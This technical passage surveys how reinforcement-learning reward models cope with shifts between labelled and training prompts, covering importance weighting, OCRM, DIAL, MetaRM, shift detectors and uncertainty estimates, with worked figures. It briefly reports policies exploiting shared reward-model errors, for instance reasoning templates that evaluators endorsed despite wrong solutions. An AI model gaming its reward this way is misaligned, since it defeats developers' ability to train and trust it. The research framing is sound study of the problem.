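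Three of these estimators belong to one family. Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, estimate the ratio between unpreferred and preferred responses with a general objective that, for prompts, becomes

E_{ρ_label}[ f′(w) · w − f(w) ] − E_ρ[ f′(w) ]

where f is any smooth, strictly convex function. Choosing f(t) = t log t − (1 + t) log(1 + t) gives the classifier's loss, f(t) = t log t − t + 1 gives KLIEP with a penalty in place of its constraint, and f(t) = (t − 1)²/2 gives least squares. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, all three recover the same ratio wherever it exists. On real prompts the embedding probably matters more than the choice of f, because it determines which prompts count as similar.

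### Effective sample size

In the 95/5 example, the weights are about 0.53 for chat and 10 for mathematics. Of 10,000 labelled pairs, the 500 mathematics pairs now carry half of the total weight, so chance features of those 500 pairs have much more influence on the reward model. The usual measure of this cost is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

The effective sample size here is 10,000² / (9,500 × 0.53² + 500 × 10²), or about 1,900. If the loss is equally variable on both kinds of prompt, the weighted pairs estimate the average loss on the RL prompts about as precisely as 1,900 labelled pairs drawn from those prompts. If only 0.5% of the pairs were mathematics, the weights would be 0.50 and 100, and the effective sample size would fall to about 199.

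With exact weights, the effective sample size, n_eff, is the number of pairs divided by C_prompt², where C_prompt is the coefficient in Tang and colleagues' error bound. More chat pairs barely help, since however many the developers add, n_eff can't exceed 2,000 with 500 mathematics pairs or 200 with 50.

Weighting mostly adds noise if the reward model can represent the true reward, but it may prevent a lasting error if the model can't. In the earlier choice between two reward functions, unweighted training picks the one that is perfect on chat but badly wrong on mathematics, while weighted training picks the one with small errors everywhere.

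### Flattened and relative weights

Developers can keep more of the effective sample size by using milder weights. Flattened weights raise each ratio to a power η between 0 and 1, so that η = 1 leaves the weights unchanged and η = 0 removes them. Relative weights compare the RL distribution with a mixture of both distributions:

w_α(x) = ρ(x) / [ α ρ_label(x) + (1 − α) ρ(x) ] = w(x) / [ α + (1 − α) w(x) ]

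No relative weight can exceed 1/(1 − α), which is 10 for α = 0.9. These are the results for the 95/5 example:

| Weights | Chat | Mathematics | Mathematics' share of total weight | Effective pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 5% | 10,000 |
| Flattened, η = 0.5 | 0.73 | 3.16 | 19% | 7,180 |
| Relative, α = 0.9 | 0.55 | 5.26 | 33% | 3,710 |
| Full | 0.53 | 10 | 50% | 1,900 |

The milder weights reduce variance but add bias, because they train the reward model for a mix with less mathematics than the RL prompts contain. That bias may be harmless. In the choice between two reward functions, training picks the right one when mathematics has more than about 5.2% of the weight, so every weighted row in the table would be enough. A less lopsided choice could need the full weights. Developers can't tell in advance which case they face, so it makes sense to try a few values of η or α and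 compare the reward models on the labelled RL pairs.

### Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply importance weights to response shift. Their method, OCRM, repeatedly retrains the reward model on the original preference pairs as the policy changes. It needs no new labels or responses:

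1. Fine-tune a starting policy π_1, have it write two responses to each prompt, and label the pairs.
2. Train a reward model on the pairs, weighted for the current policy π_i. In the first round π_i is π_1, so every weight is 1.
3. Run PPO against this reward model until the policy has trained on 100,000 samples, with a KL penalty that compares it with π_i instead of π_1.
4. Reset PPO's baseline network and its optimiser, then return to step 2 with the new policy.

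The weight is the probability of a labelled pair under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it:

w = [ P(x) · π_i(y_c|x) · π_i(y_r|x) · P(y_c preferred to y_r | x) ] / [ P(x) · π_1(y_c|x) · π_1(y_r|x) · P(y_c preferred to y_r | x) ]

= [ π_i(y_c|x) / π_1(y_c|x) ] × [ π_i(y_r|x) / π_1(y_r|x) ]

The preference probability cancels because the standard of quality stays the same. The prompt probability P(x) cancels because the method assumes that labelling and RL prompts have the same distribution. OCRM therefore corrects only for response shift. If developers add mathematics to the RL prompts, OCRM does not upweight the labelled mathematics pairs to match.

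Correcting both shifts requires the prompt ratio as well:

w = [ ρ(x) / ρ_label(x) ] × [ π_i(y_c|x) / π_1(y_c|x) ] × [ π_i(y_r|x) / π_1(y_r|x) ]

The prompt ratio appears once because both responses share a prompt. Developers have to estimate it, but they can compute the response ratios exactly if they still have the model that wrote the responses. Many public preference datasets contain responses from several models whose probabilities are unavailable, a limitation that Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge. In that case, a classifier like the one used by Xiao and colleagues could estimate the response ratios too.

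The combined weight is likely to be very noisy. If the two shifts are unrelated, their mean squared ratios multiply. The prompt ratio in the 95/5 example has a mean square of 5.26. If the ratio for each of the two responses in a pair has a mean square of 4, the combined mean square is 5.26 × 4 × 4, or about 84, and 10,000 pairs have an effective sample size of about 119.

Even that is optimistic for responses of ordinary length, because a response's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the mean square of this product grows exponentially with sequence length if the ratios at each step are independent and identically distributed. If the mean square were only 1.05 per token, it would be about 176 for a 106-token response and about 31,000 for a pair of such responses. The 278,496 pairs that Ackermann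 and colleagues used would then have an effective sample size of about nine, before any correction for prompts.

Their error bound has the same weakness. Let L_i be the expected loss on pairs written by the current policy, θ̃ the reward model found by weighted training and θ* the best reward model of the same form. With probability at least 1 − δ,

L_i(θ̃) − L_i(θ*) ≤ 4W · R_N + W · C · √( (2/N) · ln(2/δ) )

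W is the largest possible weight, C is the largest possible loss, and N is the number of pairs. R_N is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well models of this form can fit random noise. Both terms go to zero as N grows, so weighted training eventually finds the best available reward model for the current policy. But for 278,496 pairs and 95% confidence, the last term alone exceeds C once W is above about 194, so the bound guarantees nothing. A pair of 106-token responses reaches that weight if each token becomes 2.5% more likely.

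For this reason, the language-model experiments use weights that are both relative and flattened, with α = 0.9 and η = 0.001.

### How much the weights contribute to OCRM's results

Ackermann and colleagues tested OCRM on summaries of Reddit posts and on short chatbot requests from the Alpaca-Farm dataset. In place of human annotators, they used a public 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model to label the training pairs and to measure how often each policy's answer beat the dataset's reference answer.

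Besides DPO and PPO, they compared OCRM with two methods that try to keep up with the changing policy. WPO weights the DPO loss by the current policy's probability of the responses, without dividing by the original probability. RLP-SPG retrains the reward model on the current policy's answers with synthetic labels. The OCRM column gives the result after three rounds:

| Task and starting model | Before RL | DPO | WPO | PPO | RLP-SPG | OCRM |
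|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 43.7% | 47.0% | 62.9% | 57.1% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 76.1% | 77.1% | 80.5% | 72.8% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 64.8% | 64.5% | 47.3% | – | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 70.3% | 71.5% | 64.9% | – | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 12.4% | 10.9% | 21.3% | 23.6% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 67.6% | 64.5% | 66.1% | 60.8% | 69.5% |

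(For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, GRPO, an algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt, replaced PPO.)

On summaries, OCRM beats the best alternative by 8 to 11 points. On chat, it leads by only 1 to 2 points, and each chat figure comes from a single run. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the Skywork model as both annotator and judge, OCRM won 70.4% of its comparisons on summaries, and PPO won 57.0% of its own. Three rounds of OCRM with the 1-billion-parameter model took 653 minutes, only about 19% longer than the 549 minutes for ordinary PPO.

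Most of these large gains may not come from the reweighting, because OCRM also updates the reference model for the KL penalty after each round, which lets the policy move further from its starting point. In a separate summarization experiment with one run per method, PPO scored 59.6% and OCRM scored 71.7%. PPO with the updated reference but the first reward model scored 67.5%, so about two thirds of the gain appeared without any reweighting.

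The settings also leave the weights almost uniform. With α = 0.9 and η = 0.001, no pair can have a weight above 10^0.001, or about 1.002. For a pair of 106-token responses to lose half its weight, the policy would have to make every token about 26 times less likely. Such small differences seem unlikely to add several points to the win rate. A retrained reward model might instead help because it makes different mistakes from the old one, so the policy can't keep exploiting the same errors. Retraining without weights would test this explanation, but neither ablation does this.

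Strengthening the weights by raising η brought no clear benefit either. With α = 1, which turns off the relative part, the win rate was 74.3% for η = 0.001, 70.0% for 0.003, 74.3% for 0.01 and 72.2% for 0.03. The weights differ noticeably at η = 0.03, where a pair of 106-token responses gets a weight of about 1.8 if every token becomes 10% more likely. Every setting beat PPO, which scored 64.4% in this comparison.

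A toy experiment gives better evidence for the weighting itself. The policy chose points on a plane, and the reward model was a network with only four hidden units, too small to fit the bumpy true reward everywhere. Ackermann and colleagues used the full weights here and retrained the reward model every 200,000 samples. The policy came close to the optimum in three rounds, while ordinary PPO got stuck. This fits the theory that weighting helps when the reward model can't be accurate everywhere. However, a two-dimensional problem avoids the huge variance that long responses create.

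### Learning the weights from labelled target pairs

If the developers have labels on the kind of prompt they care about, they can learn the weights from those labels without estimating the density ratio. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) start with equal weights and train a reward model. They then calculate how giving each training pair slightly more weight would change the model's loss on a labelled target set, adjust the weights accordingly, and repeat.

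The training data were 155,577 votes from Chatbot Arena, and the target was a set of preferences on science, mathematics and coding. A 0.5-billion-parameter reward model trained on the unweighted votes had a loss of 0.663 on held-out target pairs, barely better than the 0.693 it would get by giving every response the same score. Training with learned weights on the votes lowered the loss to 0.557. In a separate comparison, weighting reached a loss of 0.578, while the best method for selecting a subset of the training pairs reached 0.619.

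This shows that general preference data can contain much more information about a technical domain than ordinary training extracts. But it isn't a clean test of correcting prompt shift, because qualified annotators or programs that check answers supplied the target labels, while Arena's labels come from volunteers. The learned weights may therefore discard careless votes as well as favour technical prompts. The method also used 6,796 labelled target pairs to set the weights, whereas a density ratio needs no labelled target pairs.

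Developers with that many labels could also train on them directly. Driss and colleagues tried several ways of dividing the target pairs between setting the weights and training. At every budget they tested, the best split used 250 pairs to set the weights and added the rest to the training data.

Developers with no labels on the RL prompts need another alternative to reweighting. Two methods use unlabelled text from the new domain to change the reward model's representations or its scores.

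### Aligning the representations of two domains

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) trains the reward model to represent the labelled and unlabelled domains in the same way. The method, DIAL, uses labelled pairs from a source domain and unlabelled prompts and responses from a target domain. A language model turns both into embeddings, which are the input to two small networks. One is the usual reward head, trained on the source preferences. The other is a critic that estimates the Wasserstein distance between the source and target embeddings, which is the smallest average distance the points in one set would have to move to match the other.

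Training alternates between two updates. The critic improves its estimate of the distance, and then the language model changes its embeddings to reduce that distance while still predicting the source preferences. Unlike a density ratio, the Wasserstein distance is finite even when the two domains don't overlap.

Wu and Choudhury justify this with a bound:

target error ≤ source error + (K/2) × Wasserstein distance

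K limits how quickly the reward can change as its input changes. The bound offers limited reassurance because the critic does not measure whether good responses in one domain are matched with good responses in the other. Suppose good and bad chat answers form two clusters of equal size. DIAL could place correct mathematics solutions in the bad cluster and incorrect ones in the good cluster. The chat and mathematics embeddings would match perfectly and the source error would be zero, but the reward model would misrank every mathematics pair.

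The experiments used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and four kinds of transfer. The last column gives the result of training on target labels, averaged across the datasets or languages:

| Transfer | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| Formal rewrites to original Reddit posts | 67.1% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
| Ten labelled examples to a full safety dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% | 100% |
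| Short arguments to long student essays | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

(The last row gives rank correlations with human scores, and the others give accuracy.)

DIAL closed the whole gap for translation, where each example changes language but keeps its meaning. It closed only about 14% of the gap between short arguments and essays. A simpler method, which also trained the model to generate the preferred source responses, had a slightly higher rank correlation there than DIAL, at 0.562. Adding mathematics to a chat reward model looks more like the essay case than the translation case, so alignment probably won't replace labels for mathematics.

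### Widening score gaps on new responses

In *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, Dou, Liu and colleagues noticed that as PPO changed the policy, the reward model gave increasingly similar scores to different responses to the same prompt. Their method, MetaRM, tries to restore the differences between scores using the original preference labels and unlabelled responses from the current policy.

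Let J be the average of σ(|r(x, y) − r(x, y′)|) over pairs of the policy's responses to the same prompt, up to a constant factor. It rises as the gaps widen. Each training step then has three parts:

1. Move the reward model's parameters θ a small distance in the direction that increases J, giving temporary parameters θ′ = θ + η∇J.
2. Compute the gradient of the ordinary preference loss L at θ′, using labelled pairs.
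3. Apply that gradient to the original parameters θ.

To first order, this is like adding η ∇L · ∇J to the preference loss. The extra term is lowest where a step that reduces the preference loss also widens the gaps on new responses. Dou and colleagues interpret this as learning more from the labelled pairs that help distinguish the new responses, which makes MetaRM an indirect form of reweighting.

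A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy went through several rounds of MetaRM and PPO. On helpfulness prompts from HH-RLHF, GPT-4 preferred the trained policy to the starting policy 39% of the time after one round, 73% after three and 67% after four. Against ordinary PPO, the third-round policy won 65% of comparisons and lost 5%. On summaries, the fourth-round policy won 62% and lost 31%. Some of this lead may come from the extra rounds of RL, or from choosing the best round after seeing the results.

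Another experiment is closer to prompt shift because it used new prompts from other datasets, OpenAssistant conversations for helpfulness and PKU-SafeRLHF for harmlessness. MetaRM used the policy's unlabeled responses to these prompts. Against ordinary PPO, it won 39%, tied 43% and lost 18% on helpfulness, and won 40%, tied 34% and lost 26% on harmlessness. With 100 prompts per comparison, the helpfulness lead is probably real, but the harmlessness lead could be chance.

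MetaRM could fix the weak rewards that Razin and colleagues linked to slow learning. But it widens reward gaps whether or not they point the right way, because J takes the absolute value of each gap. If a reward model scores a fluent wrong solution slightly above a terse correct one, widening that gap makes the error worse. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the original preference data stayed about the same, which is reassuring for familiar prompts, but those pairs don't measure accuracy on new ones.

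### When reweighting fails

Reweighting can't make up for missing labels. According to Chen and colleagues' analysis, if the preference data contain no examples of some kind of RL prompt, developers can at best bound the loss on those prompts, and only by making further assumptions.

The estimators return weights even when the preference data lacks some types of RL prompt, and the effective sample size can still look excellent. Suppose all 10,000 labelled prompts are ordinary chat, while half of the RL prompts are chat and half are mathematics. If the features separate only the two topics, every chat prompt has a ratio of 0.5. Because the weights are equal, the effective sample size is 10,000, which suggests no loss even though half of the RL prompts are uncovered. The average weight reveals the problem because it is 0.5 instead of 1. This check fails with KLIEP, which forces the average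 to 1, and with kernel mean matching when its limit on the average is tight.

With richer features, reweighting would give the highest weights to the chat prompts that most resemble mathematics, such as requests to convert a recipe or split a bill. The reward model may learn something about arithmetic from the preference pairs for these prompts, but nothing about checking a proof.

Near-perfect separation is a problem even when the two sets overlap somewhat. Suppose that, with equal numbers of labelling and RL prompts, a classifier assigns p = 0.001 to 9,990 labelled prompts and p = 0.99 to the other ten. Those ten have weights of 99 and the rest have weights of about 0.001, so the effective sample size is about ten. The ten prompts may belong to the only relevant pairs, or they may be classifier errors. Chen and colleagues call the extreme version a density chasm, in which both sets contain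 extremely few samples from the region needed to estimate the ratio.

The separation may also come from formatting rather than content. If every RL prompt ends with an instruction to put the final answer in a box, a classifier can separate the sets perfectly from that sentence alone. Removing such templates before computing the embeddings helps, as does using coarser features, such as topic and difficulty, which increase the overlap. But weights based on coarse features can't correct a mismatch within a group, because they treat all its prompts as interchangeable. If the labelled mathematics prompts are all arithmetic and the RL ones are all geometry, giving mathematics more weight makes the arithmetic pairs count for more and leaves geometry uncovered.

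Even correct weights may have little lasting effect on a flexible network that trains for a long time. Weights matter when the model has to trade accuracy on one pair for accuracy on another. If it can order every labelled pair correctly, it can drive the loss on all of them toward zero at once, whatever their weights. The push that training gives to widen a pair's score gap is

w · σ(−gap) ≈ w · e^(−gap) for large gaps

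In the 95/5 example, a mathematics pair has 19 times the weight of a chat pair. Training pushes equally on both once the mathematics gap is wider by ln 19, or about 2.9 points. That difference stays near 2.9 while all the gaps keep growing, so it has less and less effect on the final model.

Leaving pairs out can still matter in this situation. In a linear regression with enough parameters to fit every example exactly, reweighting the examples doesn't change the smallest solution that fits them all, as long as every weight stays positive, but dropping examples can. Driss and colleagues prove that selecting examples in such a regression can change which features the model relies on, even when every label is correct.

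Reward models usually train for one or two passes over the data and still get many pairs wrong, so training may end long before the weights lose their effect. Driss and colleagues learned weights with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, then used them to train models of up to 7 billion parameters for one pass. The loss on technical preferences fell at every size. Developers who train for longer can compare weighted and unweighted reward models on the labelled RL pairs at several points in training. If the weighted model's advantage shrinks, they can stop earlier or regularise the model more strongly.

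## Detecting prompts the reward model does not cover

Reweighting can't help with prompts that the preference data do not cover, so developers need a way to find them. They can check whether the RL prompts as a whole differ from the labelling prompts, or whether the reward model can be trusted on a particular prompt, and the answers can differ. If arithmetic makes up 2% of the labelling prompts and 40% of the RL prompts, the two sets clearly differ, but the reward model was still trained on plenty of similar questions. A single bizarre prompt among 50,000 ordinary ones will barely affect an overall comparison, even if the reward model can't be trusted on it.

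*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) makes the same distinction for a security problem, in which a customer tries to copy a language model by sending it many queries. Each query looks plausible, so a detector that scores queries one at a time can miss the attack. The paper's detector instead tests whether a whole window of traffic differs from normal use.

### Comparing the two sets of prompts

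A two-sample test estimates whether two collections could have come from the same distribution. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe a version that needs only an ordinary classifier:

1. Take equal numbers of labelling prompts and RL prompts, and mark each with the set it came from.
2. Shuffle them and hold some back.
3. Train a classifier on the rest to predict the set.
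4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out prompts.
5. Compare that accuracy with the 50% expected from guessing.

The classifier can be the one that estimates density ratios, but the test uses only its accuracy. If the two sets have the same distribution, the accuracy on n held-out prompts is approximately normal, with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). With 1,000 held-out prompts, the standard deviation is 1.6 points, and an accuracy above 52.6% would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. If the classifier's true accuracy is 1/2 + ε, the probability of detecting the difference at this 5% level is about

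Φ( (ε√n − 0.82) / √(1/4 − ε²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A classifier with a true accuracy of 55% would pass the threshold 94% of the time with 1,000 held-out prompts.

High classifier accuracy shows that the sets differ, but accuracy is a poor measure of coverage. In the earlier example, with 5% mathematics in the labelling prompts and 50% in the RL prompts, the best possible classifier is right 72.5% of the time. Cutting mathematics to 0.5% of the labelling prompts raises this only to 74.8%, although C_prompt triples. Small uncovered groups are also hard to detect. If 2% of the RL prompts are new and the rest match the labelling prompts, the best possible accuracy is 51%, and developers would need about 15,000 held-out prompts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Reading the prompts that the classifier most confidently assigns to the RL set may reveal such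 a group sooner.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares embeddings without training a classifier. A kernel gives each pair of prompts a similarity, which is 1 for identical embeddings and falls toward 0 as they move apart. Then

MMD² = (average similarity within the labelling prompts) + (average similarity within the RL prompts) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets)

Kernel mean matching sets its weights to minimise this quantity. To judge whether a value is large, developers can pool the prompts, split them at random many times, and see how often a random split gives a value at least as high.

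Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried both tests on conference papers from different research areas, using 138 to 394 held-out papers. The neural-network classifier detected the difference between areas every time for all five pairs, and the full version of MMD detected it 88% to 100% of the time. Lopez-Paz and Oquab note that MMD depends on a representation chosen in advance and that its units are hard to interpret.

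*FRAMES-VQA* (2025) illustrates the second problem. It used MMD to compare sets of 1,000 questions about images. The MMD values, multiplied by 10,000, were 20.02 for familiar questions and 23.18 for the most unusual set. Before multiplication, the value for familiar questions is almost exactly 2/1,000, which is what the formula gives if every question resembles only itself. The kernel was probably so narrow that it treated most pairs of different questions as completely unrelated, which would hide much of the real difference between the sets.

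### A detectable difference can be harmless

A formatting difference, such as a boxed-answer instruction, can let a classifier separate RL prompts from labelling prompts perfectly without making the rewards less accurate. If only the RL prompts start with the date, for example, developers can test whether the date lowers reward accuracy by adding one to held-out labelling prompts, which already have labels, and measuring accuracy again. This check is worthwhile because small changes to a prompt sometimes matter, as the RMGAP paraphrases showed.

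Almost any classifier can tell French from English, but translating the prompts lowered the accuracy of the reward model tested by LeVine and colleagues by only 2 points.

The size of a shift can also be a poor guide to how much harm it does in real traffic. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) fine-tuned language models on one group of real chatbot prompts and tested them on another. They used GPT-4o to compare the answers with those of a model trained on prompts from the test group. They measured similarity with MAUVE, a score based on clustered embeddings. The score averaged 0.96 for random samples of the same traffic.

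| What changed | MAUVE | Comparisons lost | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later months | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Different kinds of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Different location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

By this measure, prompts from different kinds of user had shifted slightly less than prompts from later months, but the models did far worse on them. The shift between locations was much larger, yet it reduced performance hardly any more. The study design explains part of this contrast, because the comparison model for later months also trained on data from the earlier months. Within the results over time, larger shifts did go with larger losses. The models tested were ordinary language models rather than reward models, so the loss rates don't carry over to rewards.

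### The energy score

To judge individual cases, LeVine and colleagues wanted a detector that needs only the reward model's scores, since the makers of reward models don't always release their training data. They adapted the energy score from image classification. A classifier produces one number per class, which tends to be higher when the input resembles that class's training examples. The energy score combines these numbers into one measure of familiarity. For a reward model, the two responses take the place of the classes:

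S(x, y₁, y₂) = −log( e^(r(x, y₁)) + e^(r(x, y₂)) )

A higher S is supposed to indicate a less familiar input. S is close to the negative of the better response's reward, so a lower reward for that response makes the input appear less familiar.

The detector was tested on the translated summaries. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen translated case gets a higher S than a randomly chosen English one, so guessing gives 50%. The last column shows how many English cases the detector wrongly flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the translated ones.

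| What was translated | AUROC | False positives at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 63.1% | 71.5% |
| Responses | 72.8% | 71.5% |
| Both | 77.1% | 60.2% |

The detector is too weak on prompts to use as a filter. If 100 of 1,000 RL prompts were unfamiliar in this way, it would flag 95 of them and about 640 of the other 900. Only 13% of the flagged prompts would be unfamiliar, compared with 10% of all prompts.

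The energy score also has a more basic weakness. Adding an offset b(x) to both rewards leaves the pairwise loss unchanged but lowers S by exactly b(x):

−log( e^(r(x, y₁) + b(x)) + e^(r(x, y₂) + b(x)) ) = S(x, y₁, y₂) − b(x)

Two reward models that make identical comparisons can therefore give completely different results for which prompts are unfamiliar. At the average rewards reported in *Rufus-Air*, for example, S is about −17.1 for Arena Human Preference and +4.2 for HH-RLHF, even though the score gaps are similar. Two bad answers to a familiar prompt can also get a high S only because they deserve low rewards.

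The Bradley-Terry confidence is unaffected by the offset, but LeVine and colleagues found that it was worse than the energy score at detecting garbled text. The reward levels in the model they tested evidently contained some information about how familiar the text was, but pairwise training does not ensure that this will be true of other models.

### Distance from the labelled data

Developers who have the preference data can measure familiarity directly, by comparing the reward model's embedding of a new case with its embeddings of the labelled ones. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, includes a linear version. Let z be the embedding of a prompt and response, and let

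H = λI + Σ (z_c − z_r)(z_c − z_r)ᵀ

where the sum runs over the labelled pairs and λ is a small constant. The uncertainty is u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), which is large if z points in a direction in which the labelled responses rarely differed.

This measure also has the offset problem when applied to one response at a time. In Zhu and colleagues' example, two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0) differ only in the second feature. If 1,000 labelled pairs all differ by one unit in that feature alone and λ = 0.01, each response has an uncertainty of about 10, but their difference has an uncertainty of only 0.03.

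Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, avoid this by training a model that reads both responses together and predicts the difference in reward. Its final layer also estimates how far the pair lies from the training data, and constraints on the network help keep dissimilar inputs apart in its representation. They trained the model on 6,766 preference pairs and tested it on two benchmarks. Its uncertainty was consistently higher on the benchmarks than on pairs from its own dataset.

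To find out whether the uncertain pairs were the ones it got wrong, they replaced its verdicts on those pairs with the verdicts of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, and then did the same for an equal number of random pairs. These are the accuracies on RM-Bench, a benchmark in which style often conflicts with correctness:

| Share of pairs replaced | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
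| None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Replacing the most uncertain 10.7% of pairs gained 3.6 points, compared with 2.0 for random pairs, so the measure finds correctable mistakes at about 1.8 times the rate of random choice. It did better on RewardBench, where replacing the most uncertain 9.2% of pairs gained 1.9 of the 5.0 points available. These results are useful because they test whether the measure detects errors, while the AUROC figures test only whether it detects translation. But both benchmarks change the prompts and responses together, so the measure may be detecting unfamiliar responses more than unfamiliar prompts.

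### Disagreement in an ensemble

Another common method is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trains models on different splits of the data or from different random seeds, then measures disagreement by the standard deviation of their scores for the same response.

Offsets can distort this measure as well. Suppose four reward models score one answer 1, 3, 5 and 7, and another answer 2, 4, 6 and 8. The standard deviation is 2.2 for each answer, yet all four models prefer the second answer by one point. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) adds a small penalty, η(r(x, y_c) + r(x, y_r))², to the training loss, which pulls each pair's scores toward an average of zero. *RewardUQ* calls this a crucial step that is often overlooked. But the penalty applies only to labelled prompts, so the models' offsets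 may still differ on unfamiliar ones. Measuring the standard deviation of the score gap between two responses removes the offset on every prompt.

Disagreement between reward models can reveal problems that held-out accuracy does not. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models of each size, using five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds. On familiar Reddit summaries, the accuracies of the 25 models of the largest size had a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. The models judged unfamiliar responses in this test, so the result doesn't show how well disagreement detects unfamiliar prompts.

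Agreement is much less informative. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each model's error into a part shared by all the models and an individual part. Averaging J models reduces only the individual part:

variance of the average's error = Var(shared) + Var(individual) / J

expected disagreement (as a variance) = Var(individual) × (J − 1) / J

With four models and no offsets, the two quantities can point in opposite directions. These are standard deviations:

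| Shared error | Individual error | Disagreement | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.15 |

The ensemble with a third of the disagreement has twice the error.

Reward models trained on the same labelling prompts are likely to share errors. If those prompts are all chat, every model may learn to treat tidy layout as a sign of quality and then prefer a tidy wrong proof to an untidy correct one. New random seeds or different subsets of the data don't add any labelled mathematics. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the loss from using an ensemble of n models shrinks as 1/√n if the models are unbiased, but warns that models fine-tuned from the same base model may have correlated errors.

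No analysis of the scores alone can rule out an error that all the reward models share. Afrin and Shihab show that adding any function h(x, y) to the true quality and subtracting it from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged. The same scores are therefore consistent with a small shared error or a large one, and only outside evidence, such as human labels or a verifier, can distinguish the two.

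In their tests with real models, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. If all pairs of judges were equally correlated, that would imply a correlation of about 0.56, and even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. The tests may understate the judges' independence, because they measured errors against another learned judge, and noise in that judge looks like an error shared by all four. But optimisation can find real shared errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), using several evaluators smoothed the reward, but performance still collapsed late in training, when the policy found reasoning templates that most evaluators endorsed even though the solutions were wrong.

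### Reward models with an uncertainty output

Some reward models produce an uncertainty estimate along with the score, which avoids the need to run an ensemble. The model in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) predicts several quantiles of the reward. The median serves as the score, and the width of an interval between quantiles serves as the uncertainty. Conformal prediction then uses held-out data to adjust the intervals so that they contain the correct value at the intended rate.

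Such calibration is reliable only to the extent that the held-out data match the RL prompts. Suppose developers adjust the intervals to contain the correct value for 90% of responses to a held-out set of 95% chat prompts and 5% mathematics prompts. The intervals could contain the correct value for 94% of chat responses but only 14% of mathematics responses. If the RL prompts were split equally between the two, that overall rate would fall to 54%.

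*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) adds a small classifier to a frozen 7-billion-parameter reward model, so that the model both scores each input and labels it as familiar or unfamiliar. Trained on synthetic examples, the classifier detected unfamiliar inputs about as accurately as the study's ideal model. The method suits developers who already know which categories their reward model handles badly, but it offers less protection against categories that nobody thought to include in the synthetic examples.

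*RewardUQ* compared four approaches: ensembles of small output networks, ensembles of lightly fine-tuned models, repeated predictions with parts of the network switched off at random, and the linear distance measure. It trained them on three preference datasets and tested them on RewardBench. None was consistently best, and the starting model mattered more than the method. Distance measures and ensembles of small output networks worked much better on a model already trained to predict rewards than on a general language model, because both rely on fixed embeddings.

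For the two models examined in detail, the error in the predicted probabilities was below 0.1 and the error in their upper and lower bounds was below 0.01. The second figure counts only bounds that are too narrow, so a method that always gave a range from 0 to 1 would have no error. The benchmark also mixes new prompts with new responses, so these results don't show which method is best at finding unfamiliar prompts.

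### Labelling a random sample of RL prompts

The most reliable check is to draw a random sample of RL prompts, have the starting policy write two responses to each, and ask annotators which is better. For prompts with checkable answers, a verifier can supply the labels instead. The share of pairs on which the reward model agrees with these labels directly estimates its accuracy in RL, at least before training changes the responses.

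If the observed accuracy is p on n pairs, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

For 400 pairs and a measured accuracy of 70%, the margin of error is 4.5 points, so the true accuracy is probably between 65.5% and 74.5%. At the prices Lambert gives for human preferences, 400 labels would cost between a few hundred and several thousand dollars. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels.

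Developers will also want results for each type of prompt. The 68.0% average on RM-Bench for the model that Xu and colleagues trained, for example, combines 91.2% on safety with 54.2% on code. But the margins widen quickly when the sample is split:

| Share of the 400 pairs | Pairs | Margin at 70% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 400 | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 200 | 6.4 points |
| 25% | 100 | 9.0 points |
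| 10% | 40 | 14.2 points |
| 5% | 20 | 20.1 points |

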